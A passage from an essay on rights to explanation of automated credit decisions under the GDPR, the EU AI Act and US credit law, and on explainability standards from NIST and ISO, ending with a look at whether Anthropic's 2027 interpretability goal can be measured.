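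The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The judgment does not specify which changes the company should describe. If either a higher income or a different address would have got her the contract, the company could truthfully mention only the income and so hide the more suspicious fact. The expert's list of the data that the company may have processed included CK's date of birth, address and sex. Learning that the result would have been different if her sex were different would not help her get a contract, but it might be her best evidence for a complaint of discrimination.

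The judgment and the Court's press release differ slightly in wording on how much she should learn. According to the English text of the judgment, she must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The addition fits the rest of the ruling, since a description of the procedure and principles would have to cover how the data were used to reach the result.

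CK cannot easily check the answer. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must let her verify that the company decided in the way it described, and had warned that otherwise any company could supply false information. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or set a test of accuracy. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever granting it would reveal a trade secret.

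The authority or court could use that material to test the explanation. For example, it could apply the principles that the company described to other customers' data and count how often they gave the company's recorded scores. This would measure the share of scores explained. The expert's list of scores would have let CK do roughly the same. The judgment doesn't require such a test, and a concise explanation may never be tested unless, as in CK's case, it openly contradicts the result. The judgment came more than five years after the first Austrian ruling.

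Article 22 also covers only decisions made solely by automated means. Under an earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score can itself be such a decision, even if a bank officer signs off each refusal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, the score counts if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. But the rule may not apply if an officer considers the score along with other things.

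### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those cases, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

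This is less demanding than the ruling in CK's case. A bank might write that its model gave the applicant 14 points, that its officers normally refuse anyone with fewer than 20, and that the officer saw no reason to make an exception. That letter would describe the model's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it wouldn't explain why the model gave her 14 points. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. On that reading, the bank would also have to give the reasons for the score. BEUC is a consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, and a court may read the article more narrowly.

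According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, the new right is likely to have limited effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. It should therefore mainly benefit people whose cases a human decided with substantial help from a high-risk system.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the article and that date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, these rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is unclear how someone could show before then that a bank's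 model is high-risk.

The Omnibus also changed the rule for older systems. The Act now applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the postponed rules start in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Read literally, this means nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and a private bank could avoid it for longer by not significantly changing its model's design. A court might reject this reading, because legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 could have put it on the list of provisions they postponed.

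The same delay affects how well a bank could comply, because it also postpones suppliers' duty to make high-risk systems transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. Until that duty applies, a bank that bought its model from another company would have to get the information it needs by agreement with that company. Enforcement is also incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum reported after the Omnibus appeared that only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which authority would be the point of contact for enforcing the Act.

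### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever method they use to decide. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It is not enough to say that she fell short of the qualifying score or the lender's internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". More than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

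Like the GDPR, this rule requires only the names of the causes. It also applies to people. If a loan officer makes the decision, his stated reasons must relate to the factors in the file that he actually reviewed. The written standard is the same for the officer and the model, so this part of the law avoids the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues object to. The officer's reasons are harder to check, however, because an examiner can recalculate a model's score but normally has only the officer's word and notes as evidence of what influenced him.

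The commentary allows lenders to choose among methods of picking the principal reasons. A lender that adds up points can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified. Or it can compare her with the average of all applicants. Suppose that a bank requires 27 points and an applicant has 19:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just qualified | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
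|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 13 | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| Time in job | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Debts | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 28 | 9 | 29 | 10 |

The first method gives her short time in the job as the main reason for the refusal, while the second gives her income. Both are accurate, because they answer different contrastive questions. The first explains why the bank refused her rather than someone who narrowly got a loan, and the second explains why she scored worse than a typical applicant. The bank could list all the factors if there were three, but it would have to choose among thirty.

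Neither answer tells her how to get a loan. If she stays in her job long enough to score 8 points for it, her total will be 25 and the bank will refuse her again. The notice is more useful for spotting mistakes. If she has been in the same job for ten years and the notice cites her short employment, she knows the bank has the wrong information.

These methods suit a scorecard, where each factor has its own points. (The shortfall from the average of all applicants then equals the size of the negative score that SHAP, the feature attribution method, would give the factor.) In a model whose inputs interact, a missed payment may matter only for people with low incomes, so it has no fixed number of points and the lender has to choose an attribution method. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it is unclear what results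 those two would give for such a model.

### Standards without a pass mark

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), published in 2021 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Its first principle is that a system should provide such explanations. The second is that the intended audience should be able to understand them, and the third is that they should correctly reflect why the system produced its output or how it works. The fourth, *knowledge limits*, requires a system to operate only under the conditions for which it was designed and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

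An explanation can satisfy NIST's first principle and still be false or unintelligible, because separate principles cover those faults. The third principle is that an explanation should be faithful, which is separate from whether the decision was correct. A model that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower may come with an accurate explanation of how it went wrong. The second principle makes explainability depend on the audience, much as Chazette and colleagues do. NIST recognises that these two principles can conflict, since a detailed explanation may be more accurate but harder to follow.

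NIST then asks how well people meet the same principles. Doctors, judges and forensic scientists have to explain important decisions, but NIST concludes from research into introspection that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable. People are also often poor judges of the limits of their own knowledge. NIST suggests that the comparison could help researchers develop benchmarks for AI systems, but it doesn't propose human performance as the pass mark. Its third principle would be a poor pass mark for people, since so many would fail it.

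ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the general AI vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that this is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system took the best course, so the definition covers causes but not justification. It doesn't specify which humans must understand, or how many factors count as important.

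ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) builds on that vocabulary. It describes methods of explaining AI systems and gives guidance on which ones suit the objectives of developers, regulators, users and others at each stage of a system's life. Neither it nor NISTIR 8312 sets a minimum level of explainability, and an inspector couldn't use either document to measure an explanation's accuracy and fail it.

The threshold is probably missing because there is no agreed definition. In 2023 Nannini and colleagues reported that the people who write AI standards did not agree on what "explainability" or "interpretability" meant, and that policies in the EU, the United States and Britain often relied on coarse notions of explanation. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission had used another word, "explicability". It covered what a system can do, what it is for and how it reaches its decisions, with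 the explanation adapted to the recipient's expertise.

### A developer's target for 2027

The AI developer Anthropic has set itself a goal that sounds more like a threshold. Its head, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By interpretability he meant methods of examining the inside of a network, which he hoped would one day work like a brain scan. He also mentioned that the law can keep opaque models out of some uses, such as assessing mortgages, because those decisions must be explainable.

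Meeting the target would require explaining causes to the developer. The terms "reliably", "most" and "problems" would need definitions before anyone could check whether it had been met. Amodei described an exercise that suggests a way to check, in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Repeating this with many kinds of fault would give a detection rate, but only for faults that somebody had thought of planting.

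The deadline is less than three months away if "by 2027" means by the start of that year, and about fifteen months away if it means by the end. The measurements Anthropic published in 2025 don't show how close the company is, because they mostly concern how well its method traces ordinary answers, and a method could trace most answers and still miss a rare fault. There is also no agreed score for deciding whether the target has been met.

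### Whether any of the rules asks for the impossible

The impossibility theorems show that no short account of a sufficiently complex system can be right about every input. None of the rules described here clearly ignores this limit, though Rao thinks that several existing regulations do. An American credit notice has to name a few factors in one decision. Article 86 requires an explanation of the "main" elements of a decision, which implies that the bank may leave others out. The technical standards don't specify how accurate an explanation has to be, so it is hard to read them as requiring perfect accuracy.

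The GDPR comes closest. The explanation must be concise and describe what the company actually did, and a complex model does not excuse the company from giving one. The Court of Justice asked for an explanation of how the company used CK's data to reach her result. A company can find out how a different income would have changed that result by running the model again, and can write the answer in one sentence, however large the model is. If "principles" instead meant a rule from which CK could work out the result for every possible customer, no company with a very intricate model could comply. The House of Lords committee's demand for a "full and satisfactory explanation" would have been harder to meet, depending on what the committee meant by "full", but it was a recommendation and not a law.

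A different theorem, the one on feature attribution, could apply to the notice of principal reasons if applicants used the listed factors as a guide to how changing them would affect the decision. The law doesn't require the factors to serve that purpose. A lender that wanted to offer such guidance could test particular changes on the model and report the results.

Amodei's target covers all of a model's behaviour, including on inputs nobody has tried, so it is much more ambitious than explaining one refusal. The theorems don't rule it out, because finding most faults doesn't require a complete explanation. A doctor can detect most fractures with an X-ray without being able to predict everything the patient will do.
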